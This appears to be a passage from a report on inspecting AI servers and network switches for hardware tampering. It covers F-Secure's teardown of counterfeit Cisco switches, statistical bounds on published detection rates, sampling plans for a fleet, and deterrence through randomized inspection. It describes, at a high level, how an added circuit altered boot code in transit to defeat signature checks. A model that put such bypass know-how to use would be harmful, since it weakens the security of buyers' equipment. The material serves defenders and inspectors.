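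The maker can often explain a difference quickly. Cisco's *Brand Protection* page offers to verify equipment free of charge. The buyer should send photographs and serial numbers first and keep the machine, because Cisco's *Brand Protection Myth Busters* mentions analyzing and destroying units that customers send back. The maker can compare a manufacturing flaw, like the misplaced copper that Sandia found, with its production records. But if the buyer suspects seeding, the people answering may work for the factory that altered the board, so the maker should support its answer with documents dated before the inquiry.

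Some authenticity checks can destroy evidence. Cisco (2022) describes one for this switch family, in which the switch signs a random number chosen by the owner and presents a certificate with its serial number. The check requires newer software, and installing an upgrade disabled Counterfeit B, so the inspector should copy the flash memory before upgrading.

### Confirming the anomaly another way

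A second method is most useful if it depends on different physics from the first. If an impedance measurement is anomalous, an X-ray image may show the part responsible. If each method wrongly flags one genuine board in 100 and their errors are independent, both will flag the same genuine board once in 10,000. But a capacitor from a new supplier could change both the impedance and the image, and then the second anomaly adds almost no evidence of tampering. Both methods will also be wrong if they rely on the same bad golden sample.

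High doses of X-rays can corrupt the firmware that the inspector will want to read later. In *Effects of x-ray exposure on NOR and NAND flash memories*, Sharma, Sivakumar and colleagues tested two types of flash chip and found no errors after normal X-ray inspection or CT scans. Errors in one type began at 250 to 450 grays, while a typical half-hour inspection delivers about 15. A copper filter 0.3 mm thick prevented errors for up to nine hours at settings that otherwise caused them.

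Other chips may be much more delicate. Microchip's *PCB Inspection Guidelines* sets a limit of 15 rads (0.15 grays) for two of its FPGA families. Sharma and colleagues' machine would deliver that in about 18 seconds at ordinary imaging settings without a filter. Frontgrade (2025), which sells a flash chip for demanding uses, recommends reprogramming flash after X-ray inspection and won't guarantee how long an exposed chip keeps its data. Reprogramming would overwrite any malicious firmware, which is another reason to copy the memory before the scan, provided the inspector can do so without unsoldering the chip. Unsoldering would disturb the joints that the X-ray is meant to show.

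### Reading the switches' firmware

F-Secure began with the least invasive method, copying the operating system from Counterfeit A through its management console. The copy's hash matched that of Cisco's official version, so nobody had altered the stored file.

The bootloaders, which start the operating system, were not in the file system. To read them, the team unsoldered the flash chips from all three switches, copied their contents and soldered the chips back. Comparing the bootloaders directly was of little use because the switches had different software versions, so the team had to search Cisco's official updates for bootloaders of the same version as those on Counterfeit A.

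The comparison showed that someone had replaced eight bytes in one bootloader and added a larger block of code at the end. After the operating system had loaded and passed its signature check, the added code altered it in memory so that it would accept the counterfeit hardware. The stored copy of the operating system was therefore clean. The failures occurred because the upgrade replaced the altered bootloader with a genuine one. On Counterfeit B, this erased some of the evidence before the investigation began.

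### Tracing the added circuit

The altered bootloader should have failed its own signature check. It passed because someone had attached a tiny extra circuit board to the underside of Counterfeit A's processor board. The top of the processor board looked normal. Two of the extra board's wires supplied power, and two went to the clock and data lines of a small memory chip. Someone had erased the markings on the extra board's own chip.

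The memory chip held code for a security processor that checks the other software at startup. Its connection was slow enough for the team to record all the traffic with an ordinary logic analyzer. The security processor read the code twice, first to verify it and then to run it. The added circuit changed some bytes during the second reading, and the altered code accepted signatures it should have rejected. Hudson had already demonstrated altering data on its way to a processor, but this circuit was in equipment that a company had bought and used.

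The team also swapped flash chips between a counterfeit and the genuine switch. The genuine switch would not boot with the counterfeit's flash, but the counterfeit began to boot with the genuine switch's flash. This supported the idea that the security processor was checking the flash and that the counterfeit's hardware was defeating the check.

### Why F-Secure found no backdoor

On Counterfeit A, the changes the team decoded only bypassed authenticity and licensing checks. Apart from the changes made by the added circuit, the security processor's code was identical to the genuine switch's. Janushkevich concluded with "a reasonable level of confidence" that nobody had added a backdoor. F-Secure thought the counterfeiters probably just wanted to make money, but warned that attackers use the same approach to install backdoors.

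Janushkevich does not say how long the analysis took, but it took less than ten months, because the failures began in fall 2019 and the report came out in July 2020.

The conclusion is much better supported for Counterfeit A than for Counterfeit B. On Counterfeit B, the counterfeiters had redesigned the board and replaced the small memory chip with an unidentified chip in a different package. A laser had removed its markings, which is hard to justify for such a simple part. The team recorded the data the chip sent, but most of it looked random and was probably encrypted, so they could not analyze it further. They also could not determine the exact function of a second chip with erased markings, because the markings on the corresponding chip in the genuine switch were uninformative.

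Janushkevich does not report opening either chip. Doing so might have identified the silicon, but not necessarily the program stored in it, and would have destroyed the team's only example.

### When a part stays unexplained

Finding no backdoor is reassuring only to the extent that the inspector could read the places where one might be. In Counterfeit A, the places the team could read included the bootloader and the security processor's code. In Counterfeit B, the security processor's code came from the unidentified chip, so the team could have missed a backdoor there. The encryption does not prove that a backdoor existed, since a counterfeiter may also want to hide the method from Cisco and rivals.

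A part's connections limit what it could do, even if its function is unknown. A part that can alter startup code could take over the whole machine. One that touches only power and ground has fewer ways to interfere, although it might still leak information. Without knowing the part's function, the inspector can't conclude that it is a spy chip or that the machine is safe, but can report that the part is unauthorized, list the signals it can reach, and say which explanations the tests ruled out.

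The buyer can reject the machine without knowing what the part is for. If the maker can't account for a part with access to sensitive signals, the machine should stay out of service. Even a bypass added only to sell counterfeits weakens the switch's security, because it makes it easier for an intruder who gets in over the network to keep that access. The buyer should store the unit, because a second example may turn up that a laboratory could test destructively while the first stays intact.

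### Who needs to know

The buyer's security team should be told as soon as a repeat measurement confirms the anomaly, because the team may need to check other machines from the same supplier and change passwords and keys that the suspect machine held. The manufacturer should also be told, even if the machine is counterfeit, because genuine machines may have the same flaw. F-Secure reported its findings on counterfeit switches to Cisco, and according to an update to SecurityWeek's *Cisco Investigating Report of Vulnerability Found in Counterfeit Switches*, F-Secure confirmed that genuine switches had the same flaw.

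Some buyers also have a legal duty to report. A US defense contract clause, *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), requires the contractors it covers to quarantine suspect parts and report them to the government's contracting officer and to GIDEP, a program through which government and industry share such reports. A part is suspect if credible evidence, which can come from a visual inspection, gives reasonable doubt that it is authentic. The clause's definition of a counterfeit includes parts altered without authorization and passed off as original, so it would probably cover a genuine board with an implant.

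The same clause forbids contractors to return a suspect part to the seller unless it proves authentic. Other buyers would also benefit from following this rule, because a seller who gets the machine back could resell it, and the buyer would lose the evidence. The buyer can still tell the seller about the problem and claim a refund, but if the seller might be involved, it is better to secure the machine and speak to the police or a national security agency first.

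## Judging a reported detection rate

How far to trust an alarm, or the absence of one, depends on how often the test is right. Published experiments mostly report excellent rates, and some report perfect ones, but they are usually small, and the researchers usually did the tampering themselves. Five questions help in judging any such rate:

- How many tampered units and how many genuine units did the researchers test?
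- What hardware did they use, and how does it compare with a server board?
- Who designed the tampering?
- Did the researchers set the alarm threshold on the same units they reported results for?
- Did whoever designed the tampering know the test and try to beat it?

Harrison and colleagues point out that papers usually report which test cases a method caught, and that most methods are tested on different cases. The tampering in a paper that reports a 99 percent detection rate may therefore have been easier to detect than the tampering in a paper that reports 90 percent.

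### What five out of five can show

If a test detects all five tampered boards in an experiment, its true detection rate could still be well below 100 percent. A test that catches 80 percent of tampered boards will catch five out of five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and a test that catches 55 percent will do so about 5 percent of the time.

By convention, statisticians stop there. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the rate at which a result this good would happen only 5 percent of the time. If all *n* tampered units set off the alarm, the bound is:

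*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

For five units this gives 55 percent. The same calculation works for false alarms, so a test that produced none on five genuine boards could still have a false alarm rate of up to 45 percent.

| Units tested, all judged correctly | If tampered: detection rate at least | If genuine: false alarm rate at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
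| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% |
| About 30,000 | 99.99% | 0.01% |

Each miss lowers the minimum detection rate that a test supports. Puschner and colleagues found 37 of 40 changed cells, or 92.5 percent, which supports a detection rate of at least 82 percent. On the 28 nm chip, they found three of six replaced cells, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 15 to 85 percent. Kulkarni and Xu detected 21 of 24 drawn-on chips, which supports a rate of at least 71 percent.

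These bounds account only for chance. They hold only if the units in the experiment resemble the ones an inspector will examine. A bound from five Arduino boards therefore applies to Arduino boards with the same implants, and no formula extends it to a 24-layer switch board.

### Why pairs of boards do not multiply the sample

PDNPulse, the impedance method, compares boards two at a time, which makes its sample look larger than it is. For the Arduino Due, Zhu and colleagues reported 20 pairs of genuine boards and 25 pairs of one genuine and one altered board. They counted each genuine pair twice, as A with B and as B with A, so the five genuine boards gave only 10 distinct pairs.

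If those 20 pairs were independent, the lack of false alarms would put the false alarm rate below 14 percent, but five boards only support a bound of 45 percent. Likewise, 25 independent detections would support a detection rate of at least 89 percent, but five altered boards support only 55 percent.

The pairs are not independent because one odd board affects every pair it belongs to. If the researchers had measured a sixth genuine board with an unusual capacitor, it could have differed from all five others and caused five false alarms. It would have added five pairs but only one new observation of how often a genuine board is unusual. One of the three genuine PYNQ-Z2 boards likewise spoiled two of the three pairs.

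Repeated measurements of one unit do not increase the number of units in the sample. Examples are de Oliveira and colleagues' gas-pump photographs and Staat and colleagues' 117 needle positions in one server.

### Thresholds and shortcuts

In many experiments, the researchers chose the alarm threshold after seeing the results. A perfect score then means only that some threshold separates the genuine units from the tampered ones, not that a threshold fixed in advance did so. This applies to Zhu and colleagues' perfect scores. Researchers can avoid the problem by setting the threshold on some units and reporting results for others. That is difficult when boards are scarce, because a researcher with ten genuine boards who uses five to set the threshold has only five left for measuring false alarms.

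The problem is common throughout computer security. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading conferences for ten common mistakes, including tuning a threshold on the test data. Every paper had at least three. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists all ten, including testing only in the laboratory and assuming the wrong kind of attacker.

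Another mistake on the list, especially relevant to circuit boards, is that software may learn an incidental difference between the two groups in the experiment. Arp and colleagues give the example of a network monitor trained on attacks that came mostly from one region, so it learned to recognize the region instead of the attacks. Similarly, if a researcher solders implants onto some boards by hand and leaves the others untouched, the software may learn to recognize soldering residue. It would then miss a cleanly soldered implant and flag a legitimate repair that left residue.

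A fair experiment includes genuine boards that someone has reworked without adding anything. Zhu and colleagues' resoldering test was this kind of check.

### When the software has already seen the circuit

Software can also score well because its training examples closely resemble the test examples. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*. They used chip netlists, which list a chip's logic gates and the connections between them. The study involved no boards or physical measurements.

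The 16 netlists came from Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with known Trojans. They had 49,124 gates, of which 340 belonged to Trojans. But they contained only five different host circuits, because Trust-Hub inserts several Trojans into copies of the same circuit. In the four circuits with more than one copy, all but two of the 46,628 genuine gates shared a name with a gate in another copy. A program trained on one copy and tested on another is therefore tested on almost the same genuine logic it was trained on.

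Xiao and colleagues calculated 36 properties of each gate, such as its number of inputs and how often its output changed in a simulation. They trained programs to label each gate as genuine or Trojan. Between experiments, they changed only which gates they held back for testing. The table shows the results for a random forest, a program that here averages the predictions of 400 decision trees. An F1 score of 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

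| Held back for testing | F1 | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of all gates | 0.914 | 85.4% | 0.06% |
| One complete netlist | 0.636 | 57.4% | 0.11% |
| All variants of one circuit | 0.460 | 39.1% | 0.31% |

The F1 score fell by half even though the program and its settings were the same in every row. The score for XGBoost, which is also built from decision trees, fell from 0.946 to 0.464. The drop remained when the researchers changed the random starting values, removed groups of properties, or left out three netlists whose files had needed a repair or an assumption.

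The detection rate also varied widely between circuits, which the average doesn't show. When the researchers withheld the serial-port circuits from training, the random forest found only 7 percent of the Trojan gates in those circuits. On another circuit, every program they tried found at least 92 percent.

All five circuits showed a drop, but if rises and drops were equally likely, all five would change in the same direction about once in 16 tries. Xiao and colleagues therefore describe only these circuits and do not claim that other chips would show a drop of the same size. They also used only one cell library and no Trojans designed to evade their programs.

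The relevant row depends on what the inspector has. Xiao and colleagues consider the mixed test reasonable if the software will only examine new variants of a familiar circuit. An inspector with golden samples of a server knows the genuine design but not the implant, so the middle row is the closest match. The bottom row is a closer match for software trained on other boards and used on a new server. The same effect seems likely in photographs and impedance curves of boards, but its size there is unknown.

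Detection software trained only on genuine units does not learn to expect a particular implant. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* takes this approach with power measurements of a microcontroller. It notes that most earlier machine-learning work relied on labeled examples of malicious behavior.

### Stand-in implants

Researchers rarely have a real spy implant to test, so they use stand-ins. Harrison and colleagues note that *Bloomberg Businessweek*'s account of the alleged Supermicro implants has too little technical detail to analyze, which leaves researchers to work with prototypes such as Hudson's. Other stand-ins, such as Zhu and colleagues' recycled chips and Kulkarni and Xu's drawn rectangles, are less like a real spy implant.

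Test modifications can be much easier to find than the real tampering they stand in for. Dorschel and colleagues found all 24 cells that Puschner and colleagues' red team had replaced at random. By the formula above, that supports a detection rate of at least 88 percent for random replacements.

The 88 percent bound is correct for random replacements, but it gives no assurance against an attacker, who would choose cells that look alike. In Dorschel and colleagues' 28 nm processor design, swapping just two such cells made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges.

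Readers could judge whether a smaller implant would escape detection if researchers described each stand-in for an implant by a physical quantity, such as its area, capacitance or power draw, and gave the detection rate over a range of values. Harrison and colleagues found few papers that measure how much a realistic attack disturbs a board.

A shared collection of implants would also make it harder for researchers to test a detection method on an implant chosen because it is easy to detect. *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (2020) describes software that generates many board designs altered to include Trojans. The researchers built a few of these Trojans on a real board and measured their side-channel signals.

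### Attackers who know the test

A detection rate is an average over the tampering in an experiment, but an attacker can choose tampering that the test is likely to miss. If a test catches implants at 99 percent of the positions on a board, an attacker who knows the other 1 percent will use only those positions.

Zhu and colleagues argue that such blind spots are hard to find because one change affects several impedance curves. The attacker would need electrical models of the board and the implant, which would usually require measuring the board's whole power network. This would deter many attackers, but an intelligence agency could buy the same server and make the measurements. For chips, Xiao and colleagues cite ATTRITION, a program that learns to build Trojans that evade detectors.

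Contests between attackers and defenders give better evidence than either side's claims. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes one in which 23 chip designers, in four teams, tried to protect layouts for a 7 nm process while three experts kept attacking with new kinds of Trojan. Even highly optimized layouts had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit. The contest tested how well designers could keep Trojans out before manufacture, so it doesn't show how well inspectors could find them afterward.

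### Missing failures and missing trials

Researchers seldom publish failed methods, so a high reported detection rate can be the result of luck. A test that flags boards by coin toss will catch five tampered boards out of five about once in 32 attempts. If 32 laboratories each try an equally useless test on five tampered boards, and only the one that catches all five publishes, readers see a perfect detection rate. A single laboratory can produce the same effect by trying many probe positions and ways of comparing curves, then reporting only the best result.

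Papers that include their failures, as Zhu and colleagues' and Puschner and colleagues' do, therefore deserve more trust.

Shaygan Tabar and colleagues attribute the small number of published studies on tamper detection partly to company secrets and sensitive uses. Server makers and governments may have better unpublished evidence, or they may have tried these methods and found that the methods do not work.

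In a blind trial, the inspectors don't know which units have been altered, or where. Puschner and colleagues' experiment on chips was close to a blind trial. They ran it because of a "glaring lack of public case studies", according to the abstract (International Association for Cryptologic Research, 2022). No comparable trial on server boards appears to have been published.

Such a trial would be expensive but possible. To support a detection rate of at least 95 percent and a false alarm rate of at most 1 percent, inspectors would have to classify 59 tampered and 299 genuine boards without an error. A manufacturer could measure genuine boards on its production line at little extra cost. An outside team could fit an implant to a board, have the inspectors examine it, then remove the implant and fit a different one elsewhere. The team would need fewer than 59 boards this way, but the results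 would be less independent, and each removal might leave traces. The inspectors should set their threshold beforehand and should not know how many boards have been tampered with.

### When tampering is rare

Even an accurately measured test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one server in 10,000 is tampered with, and a test has a 99 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false alarm rate. In a million servers, the results would be:

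| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Genuine | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, only 99, or about one in 100, come from actual tampering. The test is still useful, since a device that sets off an alarm is about 100 times more likely to have been tampered with than one picked at random. But the buyer should expect nearly every investigation to find no tampering.

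If a second test had the same rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, about half of the servers that failed both would have been tampered with. A single test could match this only if its false alarm rate were about 0.01 percent. Demonstrating that rate would require testing about 30,000 genuine servers without a false alarm, far more than any experiment described here has used.

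The share of tampered servers is unknown and varies with the circumstances. If one server in ten in a recovered stolen shipment had an implant, about 92 percent of the same test's alarms would be correct.

Some common measures are also misleading when tampering is rare. In Xiao and colleagues' mixed test, logistic regression, a simpler program, had the highest detection rate, 94.3 percent. But it also flagged 8.74 percent of genuine gates, and because genuine gates far outnumbered Trojan ones, its F1 score was only 0.286. Arp and colleagues recommend measures suited to rare attacks, such as precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

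### False alarms per component

The problem is worse when a test judges each component separately. Even at one false alarm per 10,000 components, a rack with 1.3 million components would produce about 130 false alarms, and the real alarm from a single implant would be mixed in with them. At five minutes per alarm, one person would need about 11 hours to check them all.

A test that wrongly flagged one component in 1.3 million would still average one false alarm per rack. If the errors were independent, about 63 percent of untouched racks would have at least one false alarm. To keep that share to 1 percent, the test could wrongly flag only about one component in 130 million.

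In practice the errors are not independent, which makes the work easier. A change of capacitor supplier might set off an alarm at the same position in all 18 compute trays, and the inspector could dismiss all 18 after checking the list of approved parts. But an implant placed in every tray would produce the same pattern, so the inspector should not dismiss alarms just because they match.

*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) reports that about 95 percent of the gates flagged by one early detector of Trojans in chip netlists were false alarms. The best alternative it compared reduced false alarms from 35 to 4.74 per 1,000 gates, which would still mean 4,740 false alarms on a million-gate chip.

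### Reported rates compared

None of the hardware in the table below is an AI server board. The closest are a Dell server, in which researchers looked for a needle rather than an implant, and a desktop motherboard with one different transistor. The percentages are also based on counts of different things, such as boards, photographs, needle positions and gates, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

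| Method and study | Hardware | Sample | Tampering found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, Staat and colleagues | Dell PowerEdge 2850 server | 1 server, 117 needle positions | 77–92% with cheap radio chips; 97–99% with a laboratory analyzer | None in ten days |
| Radio with tuned reflector, Shaygan Tabar and colleagues | Desktop computer | 1 computer, 250 needle positions | 77% with the fan on | 0% |
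| Camera, de Oliveira and colleagues | Gas-pump board | Apparently 1 board, 110 photographs per region | All, in 4 of 6 regions | None in those regions |
| Camera, Kulkarni and Xu | Images of bare boards | 24 altered and 177 unaltered images | 88% | 0% |
| Camera, Weiss | Production and scrap boards | Number of anomalies not given | Over 99% | Under 0.5% |
| X-ray and CT | – | No published trial with implants found | – | – |
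| Impedance, Zhu and colleagues | Arduino Due, 2 layers | 5 altered and 5 genuine boards | 100% | 0% |
| Impedance, Zhu and colleagues | Desktop motherboard, 6 layers | 3 boards with a different transistor, 4 reference boards | 100% | 0% |
| Power, Piliposyan and Khursheed | Prototype board | 100 categories of simulated implant | F1 above 99.7% at 50 mW | Included in F1 |
| Chip imaging, Puschner and colleagues | Four chips, 90 to 28 nm | 40 changes among 3.4 million cells | 92.5% | 1 per 6,600 cells |
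| Chip imaging, Dorschel and colleagues | The same four chips | 24 replaced cells | 100% | Over 5,100 cells, nearly all on one chip |
| Netlist analysis, Xiao and colleagues | Chip netlists, no physical hardware | 340 Trojan gates in 16 netlists | 39% with the circuit withheld | 0.31% of genuine gates |

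## Planning inspection for a whole fleet

Most buyers of 10,000 AI servers would not dismantle and X-ray every one before using them, so they have to choose which machines get which tests. The right choice depends on how many machines an attacker is likely to have altered. Examining a few hundred servers will probably reveal widespread tampering, but finding a single altered server can require examining almost all of them.

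### How many servers to sample

Suppose an attacker has altered *k* of a buyer's *N* servers, and the buyer inspects *n* servers chosen at random with a test that never misses. Each altered server has a chance of *n*/*N* of being in the sample, so it escapes with a chance of 1 − *n*/*N*. The chance that all *k* escape is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*, which makes the chance of finding at least one:

*P* ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

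*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies the same formula to spot checks on AI computations. If someone tampers with 100 of a computation's 1,000 blocks, checking 10 blocks at random exposes the tampering about 65 percent of the time.

For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered server, the buyer needs a sample of:

*n* ≈ *N*(1 − 0.05^(1/*k*))

If the test has a detection rate of *d*, the sample must be 1/*d* times as large. The table gives the results for 10,000 servers.

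| Altered servers | Inspections needed, perfect test | Inspections needed, test that catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 300 | About 600 |
| 10 | About 2,600 | About 5,200 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% is out of reach |

If one of the 10,000 servers were altered, inspecting all of them with the weaker test would give only a 50 percent chance of finding it. Even with four altered servers, the chance of finding at least one would be just under 94 percent.

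The last column also assumes that the test has an independent chance of catching each altered server. That would be wrong if the test always catches half of all implant designs and never catches the other half. If an attacker put the same implant in 100 servers, the test would then catch either all of the altered servers in the sample or none of them. No sample size would raise the buyer's chance of detecting the tampering above 50 percent, but adding a second test that works differently might.

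If 300 perfect inspections find nothing, the buyer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the servers are altered. Dozens of machines could still be altered. The sample needed to rule out a given percentage hardly grows with the fleet, so about 300 inspections would also be enough for a million servers. But finding a fixed number of altered machines takes more inspections in a larger fleet. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one of ten altered machines in a fleet of 100,000 would take about 26,000 inspections.

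### Why sampling misses a chosen machine

Inspecting a sample of units is a good way to detect seeding, because a factory can easily put the same change into many units. If every server has an implant, the first inspection will find it, provided the test can detect it and the reference is clean.

Sampling is more efficient when the buyer knows which production lot each server came from. Suppose the 10,000 servers came in 20 lots of 500 and someone altered every server in one lot. A buyer who ignored the lots would need to inspect 59 servers at random for a 95 percent chance of including an altered one. A buyer who inspected one server from each lot would be certain to include an altered one after 20 inspections.

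Sampling is unlikely to catch interdiction, in which an agency intercepts and alters a server on its way to a particular customer. If one machine in a fleet of 10,000 has been altered, a sample of 300 has a 3 percent chance of including it. The buyer therefore needs some check on every machine, such as comparing its seals and photographs with the sender's records.

It also helps if the attacker can't tell which machine will matter. The buyer can assign servers to jobs at random after delivery, so that nobody in the shipping chain knows which one will hold the signing keys. This doesn't help when the attacker can use any server. For example, if every server in a cluster loads the same model, an implant in any of them might be able to copy it.

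Some machines warrant thorough tests regardless of the sample's results. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that a compromise of BMCs or of the systems that manage firmware and the network can spread across a cluster. If 200 servers and switches manage firmware and the network, the buyer can inspect all of them. Machines from recovered stolen shipments and machines with broken seals also warrant thorough tests.

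### Three tiers and what they cost

A practical plan gives every server a quick check, a random sample a thorough one, and a few servers tests that destroy them. The costs below are round assumptions for illustration:

- Each server has eight GPUs and costs $400,000, so the fleet is worth $4 billion.
- Labor costs $100 an hour, and an idle server loses $20 an hour.
- The quick check takes one hour of labor and leaves the server idle for four.
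- The thorough check takes 24 hours of labor and leaves the server idle for five days. One server in 50 suffers $30,000 of damage.
- Deliveries take 30 weeks, and one $1.5 million set of X-ray and electrical equipment handles two servers per working day.
- A laboratory charges $200,000 for each server it takes apart.

| | Every server | Random sample | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 10,000 | 300 | 5 |
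| Tests | Seals, cables, component list, firmware, photographs of exposed areas | Photographs with the cooling removed; X-rays and impedance around the BMC and its memory | Fine CT scans of chosen areas; BMC and memory chips opened |
| Labor or laboratory fees | $1.0 million | $0.72 million | $1.0 million |
| Idle time | $0.8 million | $0.72 million | – |
| Equipment | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | – |
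| Hardware damaged or destroyed | – | $0.18 million | $2.0 million |
| Total | $2.3 million | $3.12 million | $3.0 million |

The three tiers cost about $8.4 million, or 0.2 percent of the fleet's value. If the quick check wrongly flags 1 percent of servers and each investigation takes 40 hours, the buyer will spend another $400,000 investigating about 100 untampered machines.

The plan's chance of finding an implant depends on detection rates that nobody has measured on AI servers. Suppose the quick check catches 20 percent of implants and the thorough one 80 percent. If only one server had been intercepted, the plan would have just a 22 percent chance of finding it, nearly all of it from the quick check. If a factory had put an implant that the quick check can never detect in 100 servers, the thorough check of the random sample would still have a 91 percent chance of finding at least one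 of them.

The five destroyed servers are likely to include an altered machine only if changes are very widespread. If a tenth of the fleet were altered, the chance would be 41 percent. The main reason to destroy them is that the laboratory can look inside their chips, which the other tiers can't do.

Giving all 10,000 servers the thorough check would raise the chance of finding a single implant to 84 percent. It would need 34 sets of equipment and cost about $105 million, or 2.6 percent of the fleet's value. Some buyers could afford that, but they might have more trouble finding people to do 240,000 hours of skilled work, and they would have to accept damage to about 200 servers. A sample of 2,600 would cost about $28 million.

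### Drawing the sample

The buyer should draw the sample after delivery, as with chips chosen for destructive tests, so that the supplier can't prepare the chosen machines. Two people should be present, and the draw should use random numbers, because a technician left to choose will tend to pick the servers easiest to reach.

Proposals for checking compliance with AI treaties make similar recommendations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors name a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers and that the data center then provide access to those chips. It also recommends short notice and random timing, which leave less time for a cover-up.

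Inspectors can work at the factory or at the data center. At the factory, they can see boards before the cooling goes on, and the X-ray machines are already there. But a factory inspection can't reveal tampering during shipping, and a dishonest factory could hide altered boards from the inspectors. An inspection at the data center can reveal tampering at either stage, but someone has to take the machine apart. It is probably best to record every board at the factory and do the random inspections after delivery.

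A third option is to inspect the sampled machines elsewhere. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring AI training, suggests moving chips to a neutral site if the owner doesn't want inspectors in the data center. It also argues that most physical attacks on a chip would leave damage that is nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection. That may be true of attacks that cut into a chip's package, but it is too optimistic for circuit boards, where a careful technician can solder on a part and clean up the residue. Moving the machines to the neutral site and back also creates another opportunity for interdiction.

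### Repairs and spare parts

A clean inspection result on arrival becomes less useful with every repair. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 NVIDIA A100 and H100 GPUs in which technicians replaced about 0.45 percent per year. At that rate, a fleet of 80,000 GPUs would need about 360 replacements a year, or roughly one a day. Technicians also replace drives, fans, power supplies and transceivers.

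Each replacement part needs the same quick check as a new machine, and the technician should photograph the open server before closing it. The buyer can add repaired machines to a pool and repeat the thorough check of the whole server only on a random sample drawn from it each month.

Spares are a convenient target for tampering because they may sit in a warehouse for years. A technician should pick one at random from stock, because ordering a part for a named server would let the supplier know where it is going. Machines that come back from an outside repair shop should count as new deliveries.

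### When inspection deters an attacker

Inspection can also prevent tampering by making it too risky. Let *G* be the attacker's gain from an undiscovered attack, *C* the cost of exposure and *q* the chance of discovery. If a discovered attack gains nothing, the attacker can expect:

(1 − *q*)*G* − *qC*

An attacker's expected payoff is negative when *q*, the chance of discovery, is greater than *G*/(*G* + *C*), where *G* is the gain if the tampering goes undetected and *C* is the loss if it is exposed. An attacker who stands to gain $10 million and would lose $90 million if exposed should give up once the chance of discovery exceeds 10 percent. If exposure would cost only $10 million, the chance of discovery must exceed 50 percent.

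If inspectors sample 300 servers from a fleet of 10,000, an attacker who alters one server has only a 3 percent chance of discovery, even with a perfect test. To deter that attacker, the loss from exposure would have to be more than 32 times the gain. An attacker who alters 100 servers has a 95 percent chance of discovery, so a loss of about a nineteenth of the gain would be enough. Sampling therefore pushes attackers toward altering fewer machines, which limits the harm even if it doesn't stop them.

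Exposure harms some attackers much more than others. A factory could lose its largest customers, while an intelligence agency might deny involvement, and the buyer may never be able to prove who tampered with the equipment. Attackers also have less to fear from exposure if buyers keep quiet about what they find, so a buyer who discreetly returns a server containing an implant does little to deter the next attacker.

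The formula assumes that an attacker gains nothing if the implant is discovered, which is reasonable if the buyer inspects the server before putting it into use. If the buyer finds the implant a year later, the attacker may already have copied the data they wanted.

Attackers can also choose the kind of tampering. *Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (2017) models a chip maker who inserts one type of Trojan and a defender who can test for only some types. The attacker pays a fine if the defender tests for the inserted type. The model's assumption that such a test always works favors the defender.

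The buyer should vary the tests from server to server. Suppose implant A would gain the attacker $20 million, implant B would gain $10 million, and exposure would cost the attacker $10 million. The buyer can afford only one test per server. If the buyer always tests for A, the attacker uses B and gains $10 million. If the buyer tests for each half the time, the attacker uses A and can expect to gain $5 million. The buyer's best plan is to test for A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, which reduces the attacker's expected gain to $2 million with either implant. The attack is still worthwhile, so deterring it completely would take a larger testing budget or a higher cost of exposure.

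### Publishing the rate and hiding the selection

An inspection can deter only attackers who expect it. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains that a defender who acts every day can build a reputation for following a particular random strategy. An attacker who believes the defender will follow that strategy may choose a less harmful attack, or none. This gives a server buyer a reason to announce that it sends a random share of every delivery to a laboratory.

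The announcement shouldn't reveal which servers will be inspected. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) studies attackers who partly observe which targets are protected at a given moment, and shows that the defender has to plan for such leaks. In a server fleet, the leak might be a list of serial numbers sent to the warehouse a day early.

Revealing an inspection strategy may not hurt the defender. According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), the defender in one class of security games should choose the same random strategy whether or not the attacker learns of it first. But a buyer can't assume that hardware inspection belongs to that class, because inspectors have weaknesses worth hiding. For example, publishing the size of the smallest implant that an X-ray can show would tell attackers how small to make theirs.

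Publicizing an inspection program also reduces deterrence if attackers had assumed the program was stronger. A company that inspects one server in 10,000 gains nothing by saying so. Companies should publish their inspection rate if it is high enough to deter attackers, publish confirmed discoveries, and keep the selection of machines and the limits of the tests secret.

### How Apple checks every server

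Apple has described one of the most complete inspection programs for AI servers. *Private Cloud Compute* covers the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. At the factory, Apple inventories each server's components and photographs them in high resolution, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the servers reach the data center, several Apple teams check them again using data from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process. Servers that pass get a digital certificate, and users' devices send data only to servers that have one.

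The accounting firm EY audited Apple's controls for May 2025 to April 2026 and concluded that they were effective enough to give reasonable assurance (EY, 2026). In the accompanying description, Apple says the controls confirm that each server arrived exactly as it left the factory. Every server must pass five checks, and one certificate-signing session may cover thousands of servers. EY did not evaluate physical security at the outside companies that host some of the servers.

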